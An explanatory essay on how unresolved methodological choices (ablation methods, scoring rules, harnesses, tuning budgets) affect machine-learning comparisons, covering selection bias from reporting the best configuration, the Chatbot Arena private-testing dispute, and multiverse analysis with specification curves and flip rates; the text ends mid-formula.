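# Reporting experimental comparisons that depend on unresolved methodological choices

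## What an unresolved methodological choice is

An unresolved methodological choice is a decision in the design of an experiment that has more than one defensible option and no settled answer in the field. Machine learning has many. To compare two language models on arithmetic, for example, researchers must decide how to word the questions, how many solved examples to show the models first, and whether to accept "about 12" when the answer key has "12". *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) examined eight aspects of evaluation design on 80 tasks in four languages. It calls the evaluation of language models "largely pre-scientific" because researchers face many design decisions with little guidance.

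An unresolved choice matters mainly when its options lead to different conclusions, which they often do. A result obtained with only one option then depends partly on that option.

### What goes into a comparison

A comparison is a claim that one method, model or representation does better than another on some measure. Every comparison also has a configuration, which is one complete assignment of options to all the choices in the experiment. Authors tend to state the two things compared and the measure prominently, and leave the configuration to an appendix or the code. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Wei-Jung Huang, 2026) makes this point about leaderboards for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. Each score on such a leaderboard belongs to the model together with its prompts, tools, stopping rule, budget and whatever decided which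 attempts were successes, although readers attribute it to the model alone.

Much of the trouble comes from choices about probes, ablations and harnesses.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output). If the probe does well on new inputs, the researcher concludes that the activations carry information about the property. The researcher has to choose how powerful to make the classifier and which layer of the model to read.

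An ablation replaces part of a model's internal activity to show what that part contributes. Researchers use ablations to find and test circuits, the parts of a model's computation said to produce a particular behaviour. They can replace an activation with zeros, its average over many inputs, its value on some other input, or noise. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

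A harness is the code and settings used to run a model on a benchmark and score its answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on one benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles: 62.7% with a harness that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. A comparison therefore needs the same harness for both models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the first harness. The gap is about 92 points in that comparison and about 55 when both models use the first harness.

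### Four things that look alike

An unresolved choice is easy to confuse with a setting to tune, random variation, or a mistake. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a researcher should do when two options give different results.

Researchers tune a setting by keeping whichever option works best. The usual example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes a model. Nobody has a principled view on the correct learning rate, so people try several on validation data, keep the best and report the score on separate test data. This is fair in a comparison as long as both methods get similar tuning effort, and that effort matters. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) ranked seven algorithms for spotting unusual data and found that changing their tuned settings affected the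 rankings far more than changing the random seed did. So although tuning can settle the learning rate, how much tuning to give each method may well be an unresolved choice.

Random variation calls for averaging. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and no one would defend seed 7 against seed 8. Poldrack, in *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, ran two classifiers on 50 synthetic datasets with 1,000 seeds each. Their average accuracies were 0.7276 and 0.7280, which is a tie for any practical purpose, yet for particular seeds either one could beat the other by almost 10%. *Measured or Real?* (2026) writes the idea as an equation:

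$$\hat{\theta}_{i,s} = \theta_i^* + e_{i,s}$$

The left side is the measurement of item *i* under seed *s*, $\theta_i^*$ is the average over all the seeds one might have drawn, and $e_{i,s}$ is noise. More seeds bring the researcher's average closer to $\theta_i^*$.

When one of the options is a mistake, the researcher should discard it. Juli Huang (2026) gives an example in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Each layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads and then mixes them together. Huang audited existing code that was supposed to switch off one head and found that it zeroed a slice of the output after the mixing, when the slice already held contributions from every head in the layer. The correct code zeroes the head's slice before the mixing.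 Across the 144 heads, the two versions gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A researcher should not present these two lists as a range of defensible answers, because one comes from incorrect code. Benchmarks also contain mistakes. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) cites work that found errors in MMLU, a widely used test of language models, and correcting those errors changes the ranking of models.

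None of these responses works for an unresolved choice, and Huang's study also has one of those. After putting the ablation in the right place, Huang still had to choose a replacement value for the head's output, and chose zero. An output of exactly zero never occurred in training, so part of the measured effect could come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Huang says that replacing the output with its average, or with its value on another input, would be a natural check, but did not run it. There is no bug here to fix. Keeping the option that gives the larger effect would be wrong, because a larger effect doesn't indicate a better measurement. Averaging the two effects would produce a number, but it is hard to say what that number would estimate.

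A choice that is unresolved now may be resolved later. If someone showed that zero ablation always exaggerates an attention head's importance, it would become a mistake with a known correction, at least for measuring importance.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, coined "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to collect more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to combine and which variables to control for. Their example came from about 30 articles in one journal, most of which excluded some reaction times as too fast. "Too fast" could mean under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, the fastest 2.5%, or more than two standard deviations from the mean. The cut-offs for "too slow" ran from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. "None of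 these decisions is necessarily incorrect", they wrote, so a researcher can justify any of them, including the one that gives the hoped-for result.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) trace the idea to around 2010, when they had stopped believing many of the findings they discussed in their journal clubs. Their best guess was that researchers were running many analyses on the same data and reporting the statistically significant ones, a habit they later called "p-hacking". They did not suspect fraud. The 2011 paper attributes the behaviour to ambiguity about the best decision and the wish for a significant result, without accusing anyone of malice.

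Researcher degrees of freedom and unresolved choices overlap but differ. A psychologist who tests for significance after every few participants, and stops as soon as the result is significant, is using a degree of freedom. When to stop is not an unresolved choice, though, because fixing the stopping rule beforehand is a known remedy. An unresolved choice also exists whether or not anyone exploits it. If a researcher picks one ablation method in good faith and never tries another, the result may still depend on that pick. Selective reporting, which is publishing only some of the configurations that were run and choosing them by their results, worsens this problem but does not create it.

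### Unknown answers and different questions

Some choices are unresolved only because nobody yet has the evidence to tell which answer is right. These are *unknown-answer choices*. Suppose a family wants to know which of two suitcases is heavier and owns two old bathroom scales. One scale shows the blue suitcase as heavier, and the other shows the red. One suitcase really is heavier, and testing both scales with a certified weight would show which scale to trust.

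Other choices, called *different-question choices*, are unresolved because each option answers a different question. Suppose one bus usually takes 30 minutes but occasionally takes an hour, while another always takes 35. The first is faster on average, but the second is the safer choice for getting to a job interview on time. Timing another thousand rides would give more precise estimates for both buses but wouldn't settle which is "better", because that depends on what the journey is for.

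One decision can involve both kinds of choice. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, imagine a study of whether inflammation causes depression, in which the analyst must decide whether to adjust for fatigue. If fatigue is a result of both inflammation and depression, adjusting for it distorts the estimate, and the analyst should leave it out. But fatigue might instead be a step on the way from inflammation to depression. Which of these is true is a biological question, so this part of the decision is an unknown-answer choice. If fatigue is a step on the way, adjusting for it gives the direct effect of inflammation and leaving it out gives the total effect. The analyst must then choose which effect to care about, and biological facts can't settle that.

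The estimand is the exact quantity a researcher wants an experiment to estimate. In a different-question choice, changing the option changes the estimand. Wei-Jung Huang gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems taken from multiple code repositories. Two leading entries solved 79.2% and 78.8% of its 500 problems, a difference of two problems. This comparison weights every problem equally. One could instead weight every repository equally, so that a repository with many problems doesn't dominate the score. Both estimands are reasonable, and an entry that leads on one may not lead on the other.

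Whether a variation counts as noise or as a choice can even depend on the estimand. *Measured or Real?* treats prompt wordings and the order of answer options as variation to average over, much like seeds. That makes sense for estimating how a model does across the wordings people might use. A company that will send one fixed prompt a million times has a different estimand, the model's performance on that prompt, so the average over wordings is irrelevant to it.

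*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, suggests that zero and mean ablation measure different quantities, rather than one being a better measure of the same quantity. It splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of inputs and the deviation from that average on the present input. Zero ablation removes both parts, so it measures what the model loses without the head, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so it measures what the model loses without the head's response to that particular input. Some of the disagreement between the two methods is probably still factual, since experiments could determine how much the unnatural value of zero disturbs the rest of the model beyond the loss of the head.

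### The same winner, a varying margin, or a reversal

The claim a researcher may make depends on how the comparison changes across configurations. A conditional claim states the configuration under which it holds, as in "A beats B when we ablate with zeros". A robust claim holds under every configuration in a declared set. The researcher has to declare the set because robustness is easy to achieve when the set is small, and a result that holds under two nearly identical prompts is only weakly robust.

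Take methods A and B and three configurations. The table gives A's lead over B in percentage points, with invented figures.

| State of the comparison | Config. 1 | Config. 2 | Config. 3 | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner everywhere | +10 | +10 | +11 | A beats B by about 10 points |
| Same winner, varying margin | +10 | +3 | +25 | A beats B, by 3 to 25 points |
| Reversal | +10 | +3 | −8 | A beats B under 1 and 2, B beats A under 3 |

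The top row needs the shortest report, with only the claim, the set of configurations, and one typical figure. Islam and Mohammed (2026) describe a case close to this in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*. They compared methods for predicting how much individual customers of their employer would spend each month, first over six months and then over twelve. Errors rose at the longer horizon, but no method moved more than three places in the ranking, and the one the company uses stayed near the bottom. They can say that this method does badly on individual customers and add in half a sentence that the horizon doesn't change that result.

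When the choice changes the margin but not the direction of the result, the report has to give a range or state which configuration produced each figure. Someone deciding whether to pay for a switch from B to A needs this information, since a 25-point gain is probably worth the money but a 3-point gain may not be. Even a scoring rule that looks harmless can shift a margin. On tau2-bench, another agent benchmark, Wei-Jung Huang found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, rather than scoring a single attempt, raised scores by between 17.7 and 20.4 points. Because the gains differed by up to 2.7 points between systems, the rule could erase a two-point lead but would have little effect on a fifteen-point lead.

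A reversal is a change of winner when the configuration changes, and it rules out any claim about which method is better overall. Islam and Mohammed found one when they changed what the methods predicted. On the company's total sales, the method in use ranked second of nineteen, and no rival was significantly better. On individual customers, it ranked twenty-third of twenty-five, and nineteen rivals were significantly better. Because the two tests also differed in other ways, Islam and Mohammed reran them with the same nineteen methods and dates, and the method in use still fell from second to seventeenth. Averaging those two ranks would put it near the middle, where it ranked on neither task.

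A report of a reversal should name the choice that causes it. What else it should include depends on the kind of choice. Total sales and individual customers are different questions, so the report can give both results, each with its estimand, and a finance department and an account manager can each use the one they need. If the reversal had come from an unknown-answer choice, at most one of the two results would be right about the quantity of interest. The winner would then be unknown, and it would help to say what evidence could decide between the options.

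A change of sign can occur without a real reversal. If A leads by 0.4 points under one configuration and trails by 0.4 under another, and the uncertainty is two points either way, both results are probably ties. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, form 45 possible pairs. When Wei-Jung Huang required a lead of at least two points and a 95% interval that excluded zero, only five pairs had a stable winner. In one other pair, the result depended on how the problems were weighted, and the remaining 39 were too close to call.

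## Why reporting only the best configuration misleads

A researcher who tries ten configurations and publishes the one with the largest lead will tend to overstate that lead, even if each measurement was accurate on average. A lead can be largest because the method does well in that configuration or because the measurement error happened to favour it. Choosing the largest lead selects for both, so the published figure usually includes some luck that a repeat of the experiment would not.

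### How large the bias is

Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and a researcher measures A's lead over B in $k$ independent configurations. Each measured lead is zero on average and has standard deviation $s$, with normally distributed errors. The largest lead, $M$, is below some value $x$ only if all $k$ leads are below $x$, so

$$P(M \le x) = \Phi(x/s)^k$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Differentiating this expression gives the distribution of $M$, and the average of that distribution is

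$$E[M] = s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal bell curve. Numerical integration gives about $1.54s$ for $k = 10$ and $1.87s$ for $k = 20$. If $s$ is two percentage points, publishing the best of ten configurations gives A an average lead of about 3.1 points over a method that is exactly as good.

Configurations in a real experiment often share a test set and most of their code, so their errors tend to move together. If every pair of leads has the same correlation $r$, the lead in configuration $j$ can be written as

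$$D_j = s\left(\sqrt{r}\,C + \sqrt{1-r}\,U_j\right)$$

where $C$ is an error common to all the configurations, $U_j$ is an error specific to configuration $j$, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. The common error shifts every lead by the same amount, so it has no influence on which lead is largest, and it averages zero. Selection acts only on the $U_j$, and the bias is therefore the earlier figure multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. The table gives the average of the largest lead, in units of $s$, when the two methods are equal.

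| Configurations tried | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.59 |

When results are highly correlated across configurations, reporting only the best one introduces little selection bias, but any error the configurations share remains. If ten configurations use one test set that happens to suit method A, A may win in all ten, and an eleventh configuration on the same test set will not expose the problem.

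Decision analysts met the same bias when choosing between projects by their estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the disappointment, or "postdecision surprise", that follows when people take such estimates at face value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that this disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move apart. An option that is far ahead will win with or without luck. Similarly, an exaggeration of three points matters little if A's true lead is 25. Readers who knew $k$, $s$ and $r$ could estimate the bias and subtract it, but they can't do this when researchers publish one configuration without saying how many others they tried.

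### What one win is worth as evidence

The bias also affects how much a reported win should change a reader's mind. A likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the report if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the report does not favor either hypothesis.

Suppose there are ten independent settings, and A wins in any given setting with probability 0.9 if it is generally better and 0.5 if it has no general advantage. Consider first a researcher who commits to one setting before seeing any results (the idea behind pre-registration) and finds that A wins there. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so a reader who started at even odds should now assign a probability of about 64% to A being generally better.

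Now suppose that the researcher runs all ten settings and reports a win in one chosen afterwards. This is possible unless A loses all ten times, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1-0.1^{10}}{1-0.5^{10}} \approx 1.001$$

The researcher was almost certain to have a win to report under either hypothesis, and the reader should stay at even odds.

If the researcher instead reports that A won in nine of the ten settings, the ratio is

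$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.5^{10}} \approx 40$$

and the reader should move from even odds to about 98%. The experiment is the same as before, and the researcher has only reported more of it.

In the full report, each win multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8 and each loss multiplies it by 0.2. Eight wins give a ratio of about 4.4. Seven give about 0.5, which slightly favours the hypothesis that A has no general advantage. A third hypothesis, that A wins in 70% of settings, would fit seven wins better than either of the other two. The statement "A wins in this setting" is true of all these records, and also of a record with one win and nine losses.

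Correlation between the settings brings the numbers closer together. In the extreme case, all ten settings always agree, so the researcher has in effect run one setting ten times. Picking a setting afterwards then does no harm, because every setting gives the same answer, but ten wins out of ten are no stronger evidence than one win. For a milder case, the table uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two settings.

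| Report | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins in a setting picked afterwards | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.8 |
| A wins in a setting fixed in advance | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A wins in nine of ten | 40 | 6 | cannot happen |
| A wins in ten of ten | 357 | 39 | 1.8 |

Even a weak correlation between the results from ten similar prompts removes most of the evidential weight that the full report would have if the prompts were independent. At a correlation of 0.1, though, nine wins out of ten are still much better evidence than one win picked after seeing the results.

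### False positives in simulated experiments

The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from psychology, where researchers usually ask whether a result is statistically significant. At the conventional 5% level, a single test of an effect that doesn't exist should be significant one time in twenty. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, comparing two groups of 20 people in the basic design, and let an imaginary researcher try several analyses. They generated 15,000 samples for each scenario and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

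| What the researcher could vary | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether to control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
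| All four together | 60.7% |

In the first row, the researcher has three tests. Three independent tests would give a false positive 14.3% of the time, but the rate here is only 9.5% because the tests are correlated. Two of them use measures with a correlation of 0.5, and the third uses the average of those measures. It would take about 18 independent tests to reach 60.7%, yet no single decision in the table looks extreme. A stricter threshold only partly helps, since 21.5% of the samples still gave a result significant at the 1% level with all four kinds of flexibility.

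Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment to show what this flexibility can produce. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and asked for their dates of birth. When they adjusted for the age of the participants' fathers, those who heard the Beatles song were almost a year and a half younger than the others (*p* = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so the finding must be false, even though the participants were real and the statistical methods legitimate.

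These percentages don't carry over directly to machine learning, where many comparisons involve no significance test and test sets are often much larger than a sample of 40 people. But there too, a few ordinary decisions, each with two or three options, multiply into many chances to find a favourable result.

### Choosing without a conscious search

Researchers who ran only one analysis may feel that none of this applies to them. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that it can. They write $y$ for the data, $T$ for the test, and $\phi$ for all the choices made in the analysis, and distinguish four procedures:

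1. There is only one possible test, $T(y)$.
2. The researcher chooses the test from several before seeing the data, $T(y;\phi)$.
3. The researcher runs one test but would have run a different one on different data, $T(y;\phi(y))$.
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$.

Critics who raise the problem of multiple analyses often seem to accuse researchers of the fourth procedure. The researchers truthfully reply that they ran one analysis, as if this showed that they had followed the second. Gelman and Loken think most of them followed the third.

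The third procedure is easy to fall into when evaluating language models. For example, a researcher might read some of the outputs before writing the scoring code, notice that method A often gives the right number in the wrong format, and decide that the scoring should ignore format. If method B had been the one with formatting errors, the same researcher might have decided that following the format was part of the task. Both decisions are reasonable, but each would favor A, even though the researcher writes only one scoring rule and computes only one result.

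Gelman and Loken describe a related argument from Humphreys and colleagues. A researcher with several reasonable measures may argue, perhaps correctly, that the one with a significant result is probably the least noisy. The mistake is to then draw conclusions from that measure alone, as though it had been the only candidate.

Selective reporting is hard to fix by disclosure alone. The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values says that readers need to know which analyses the researchers ran and how many. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replied that this is not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different. Researchers may not know what they would have done, but they can run the other reasonable analyses on the data they have to see whether the choice made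 a difference.

Gelman and Loken add that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large and measurement errors were small. They are concerned about small, noisy effects, and many comparisons between leading models involve gaps of a point or two.

### Reporting the tuning effort

Machine learning has its own version of the problem in tuning. By 2019, researchers comparing language-processing models typically reported the test score of the best version they had found, often without saying how many settings they had tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how good the best version is likely to be after $n$ trials, for every $n$ up to the number actually run. If the settings come from random search, the estimate is

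$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

Here $V_n^*$ is the best validation score among $n$ trials, the sum runs over the observed scores $v$, and $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of all trials that scored $v$ or less. As in the derivation of the bias above, the best of $n$ scores is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are. The formula needs no extra experiments, because it uses scores the researchers already have.

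Dodge and colleagues compared two methods of judging the sentiment of film reviews, with 50 trials each. Logistic regression, a simple method, had the higher expected score for budgets of up to 10 trials, while a convolutional neural network did better with more. Reporting only each method's best result would have made the neural network the winner, which is poor advice for someone who can run only five trials. In another comparison, the winner changed twice as the budget grew from under two hours to ten days of computing.

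In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the formula is too low on average for $n$ above 1, because it treats trials as drawn with replacement and so can count the same trial twice. With three scores of 60, 70 and 80 and $n = 2$, the formula gives 74.4. Averaging the higher score over the three possible pairs of different trials gives 76.7. Tang and colleagues recommend this second method, which is unbiased. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the original formula's error led to choosing the wrong model for budgets of 20 or more. They also found that a common way of computing 95% confidence intervals captured the true value only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) supplied confidence bands with the stated coverage, and *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) gives a way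 to extend the curve beyond the trials already run.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A recent dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and could publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including a separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting models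 prompted the study.

They estimated the benefit of private testing in two ways. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. By the formula for the best of $k$, the versions' measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce the first figure and about 65 to produce the second. The simulated benefit therefore depends heavily on how much the scores are assumed to vary between versions.

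Singh and colleagues also submitted real models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation reflected an arbitrarily chosen variance and that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. It also said that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates two effects that the simulation combined. Luck in the votes disappears with more data, but some versions really are better, and Arena considers it part of a benchmark's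 job to help a company find them.

The distinction is correct, and it weakens the claim that private testing inflates a particular model's score by 50 or 100 points. But Arena's figure of 11 points comes from simulating identical submissions, so it measures only the effect of luck. When the versions really differ, a company that chooses the best of 27 has an advantage over a rival that submits only one, and new votes won't remove it. This advantage matters to readers who use the leaderboard to judge which company builds better models, though not to those who only want to know how good the released model is on Arena. Singh and colleagues show in another simulation that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one in this way.

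A version can also do better on Arena without being better elsewhere. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was customised for human preference. They added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard separately.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions and receive the results privately. When a company releases a model tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for luck in the earlier score, but readers still don't learn how many versions the company tried.

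### When the best configuration is the right one to report

Reporting the best configuration is correct when the claim is about attainable performance, both methods were tuned equally, and the final scores come from held-out data. For example, a hospital choosing between two programs that transcribe doctors' notes will tune whichever one it buys, so it wants to know how well each can perform after tuning, not its average over bad settings that nobody would use.

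Scoring the chosen setting on held-out data removes the bias that comes from picking the highest validation score. Suppose the validation score of setting $j$ is $\theta_j + e_j$, where $\theta_j$ is its true performance and $e_j$ is an error that averages zero. Choosing the highest score favours settings with a large positive $e_j$. A separate test set gives $\theta_j + e'_j$, and the new error still averages zero because it did not affect the choice. The bias returns if the researcher looks at the test scores of several settings and reports the best one.

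Reporting only the best configuration is defensible only if the methods were tuned equally and compared on held-out data, because held-out data can't correct for unequal tuning. The report should also state the tuning budget, because the winner can depend on its size even when every method gets the same budget, as with logistic regression and the neural network.

The defence fails when the choice changes the question being asked. Suppose A and B answer the same arithmetic problems. B scores 74% and A scores 70% when the format must match the answer key exactly, but A scores 85% and B scores 80% when any correct number counts. Changing the learning rate changes the model and can improve its answers, whereas changing the scoring rule leaves the answers as they were. It would therefore be a mistake to call the lenient rule A's best configuration, because people who use A gain nothing from it.

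The safeguards don't help here either. With enough new test problems, A will still win under the lenient rule and B under the strict one, because both results are real. Scoring both methods under both rules treats them equally, but the researcher still doesn't know which rule to report. Letting each method use its own best rule would be worse, since some comparisons would then set one method's lenient score against the other's strict one.

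Reporting the best tuned setting and reporting the most favourable question estimate different kinds of quantity. Let $\theta_A(h)$ be method A's true performance with tuned setting $h$. Users care about A's best attainable performance, $\max_h \theta_A(h)$. Now let $\theta_A(q)$ and $\theta_B(q)$ be the true performance of methods A and B on question $q$. Reporting only the most favourable question gives $\max_q\,[\theta_A(q) - \theta_B(q)]$, which is A's largest lead on any question the researcher thought to ask. A positive value means only that A beats B on at least one of those questions.

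The defence that the best result shows attainable performance also doesn't fit choices whose right answer is unknown. When two ablation methods disagree about an attention head's importance, the larger figure is not a level of performance anyone can reach.

Some choices, such as a prompt's wording, can be either tuning or a change of question, depending on the claim. A company that will keep using one prompt can fairly report the best one it found for each model, but someone studying how well the models serve the general public can't. When an experiment contains both kinds of choice, the researcher can tune separately for each question. For example, they can find the best learning rate for each method under strict scoring and again under lenient scoring, then report which method wins under each rule.

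## How to measure the dependence on the choice

The most direct way to measure how much a result depends on unresolved choices is to run the experiment under every defensible configuration and report all the results, which is called a multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method under this name and reanalysed a psychology study that had claimed women's political preferences depend on their menstrual cycle and relationship status. According to *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell et al., 2022), the claimed effect was highly sensitive to the analysis choices, above all to the definition of "single".

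### Running the analysis

The first step is to list the choices. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for several disciplines, advises researchers to fix the measure of interest and then go through the study stage by stage, from measurement and data processing to the model and estimation method. The choices people miss are usually the ones they make out of habit. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) gives the example of taking the logarithm of income because that is common practice.

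The second step is to list the defensible options for each choice, with a source for each. Short and colleagues count an analysis as defensible if it could pass peer review as the only one in a paper. They suggest finding options through a systematic literature review, a panel of experts, or a call to many teams for their preferred analysis. Steegen and colleagues took their options from the original authors' earlier publications. In a benchmark comparison, the source might be the default setting of a published harness. Citing sources makes it harder to pad the list with options nobody would use, and lets readers check those sources for missing options.

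Third, the researcher combines the options and removes the combinations that make no sense. Four choices with three, two, three and two options give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 configurations. Some may be impossible. For example, a harness can't score answers by the probability a model assigns to them if the model's provider returns only text. Others are possible but indefensible, such as strictly discarding outliers from a small sample and then fitting a complex model to the rest. Short and colleagues want the report to list these exclusions with reasons, because dropping configurations gives the researcher another opportunity to favour a result.

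The fourth step is to run everything that remains and keep a record of what fails. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats failures as findings. Complex models sometimes don't converge, and researchers tend to change settings until something runs and leave those changes out of the paper.

Linde and colleagues applied the method to a study of 61 news outlets, which had found that outlets write more about China when their country trades more with it. The original coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.34. They varied six choices, including the list of keywords that identify an article about China and the number of matches an article needs, which gave 144 combinations. All the estimates were positive, and most, but not all, of the intervals excluded zero. The direction of the estimated effect is therefore robust across these combinations, but the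 claim that the effect is statistically distinguishable from zero is conditional on the choices.

### Reading a specification curve

The last step is to display the results. A common display is the specification curve, from *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020). The upper part plots the estimate from each configuration, sorted from lowest to highest. The lower part has a row for each option and a mark under every estimate that used it.

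The table below is a small specification curve with invented figures. It compares methods A and B on the same questions under two scoring rules, with zero or five solved examples in the prompt, and with two wordings of the instructions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's lead (points)** | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +9 | +11 |
| Strict scoring | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
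| Lenient scoring | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| No examples | ● | | ● | | ● | ● | | |
| Five examples | | ● | | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Wording 1 | | | ● | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Wording 2 | ● | ● | | | ● | | ● | |

The top row crosses zero in the middle, so there is a reversal. Options whose marks bunch at one end show which choice causes it. The marks for strict scoring are all on the left and those for lenient scoring are all on the right, so the scoring rule decides the winner. The marks for the two wordings are scattered, which suggests that wording matters little. The two largest leads both occur with five examples, but only under lenient scoring.

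A real curve should also show the uncertainty of each estimate, since a one-point lead may be a tie. Short and colleagues also mention that the curve doesn't easily show differences in the order of processing steps, and that it becomes hard to read with thousands of configurations.

### Flip rate and modal share

Two numbers can summarise how often the conclusion changes. The flip rate is the probability that two different configurations, picked at random from the set, give different conclusions. If $n_c$ of the $N$ configurations give conclusion $c$, then

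$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The first configuration gives conclusion $c$ with probability $n_c/N$, and the second then gives the same conclusion with probability $(n_c-1)/(N-1)$. The probability that they agree is the product of these two probabilities, summed over all conclusions. $F$ is one minus this sum.

The modal share is the share of configurations that give the most common conclusion. Take again the ten settings of which A won nine. The modal share is 0.9, and the flip rate is

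$$F = 1 - \frac{9 \times 8 + 1 \times 0}{10 \times 9} = 0.2$$

A won under nine of the ten settings. If two research groups each picked a different one of these settings at random, they would disagree about the winner one time in five, which is perhaps more than a reader would expect. This flip rate of 0.2 would rise to 0.56 if each method had won five times.

When there are only two possible conclusions and $N$ is fixed, the modal share and the flip rate determine each other. With three possible conclusions, the same modal share can occur with different flip rates. For example, six wins for A and four for B give a modal share of 0.6 and a flip rate of 0.53, while six wins for A, two for B and two ties give the same modal share but a flip rate of 0.62.

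Neither measure accounts for the size of a lead. A lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20 unless the researcher decided beforehand what counts as a tie, so researchers should report the range of leads alongside both measures.

### Which choice matters most

Variance decomposition divides the variation in the results among the choices that produced it. Let $Y$ be A's lead and $x_i$ the option taken for choice $i$. The main effect of choice $i$ is the share of the variance that remains after averaging over all the other choices:

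$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid x_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

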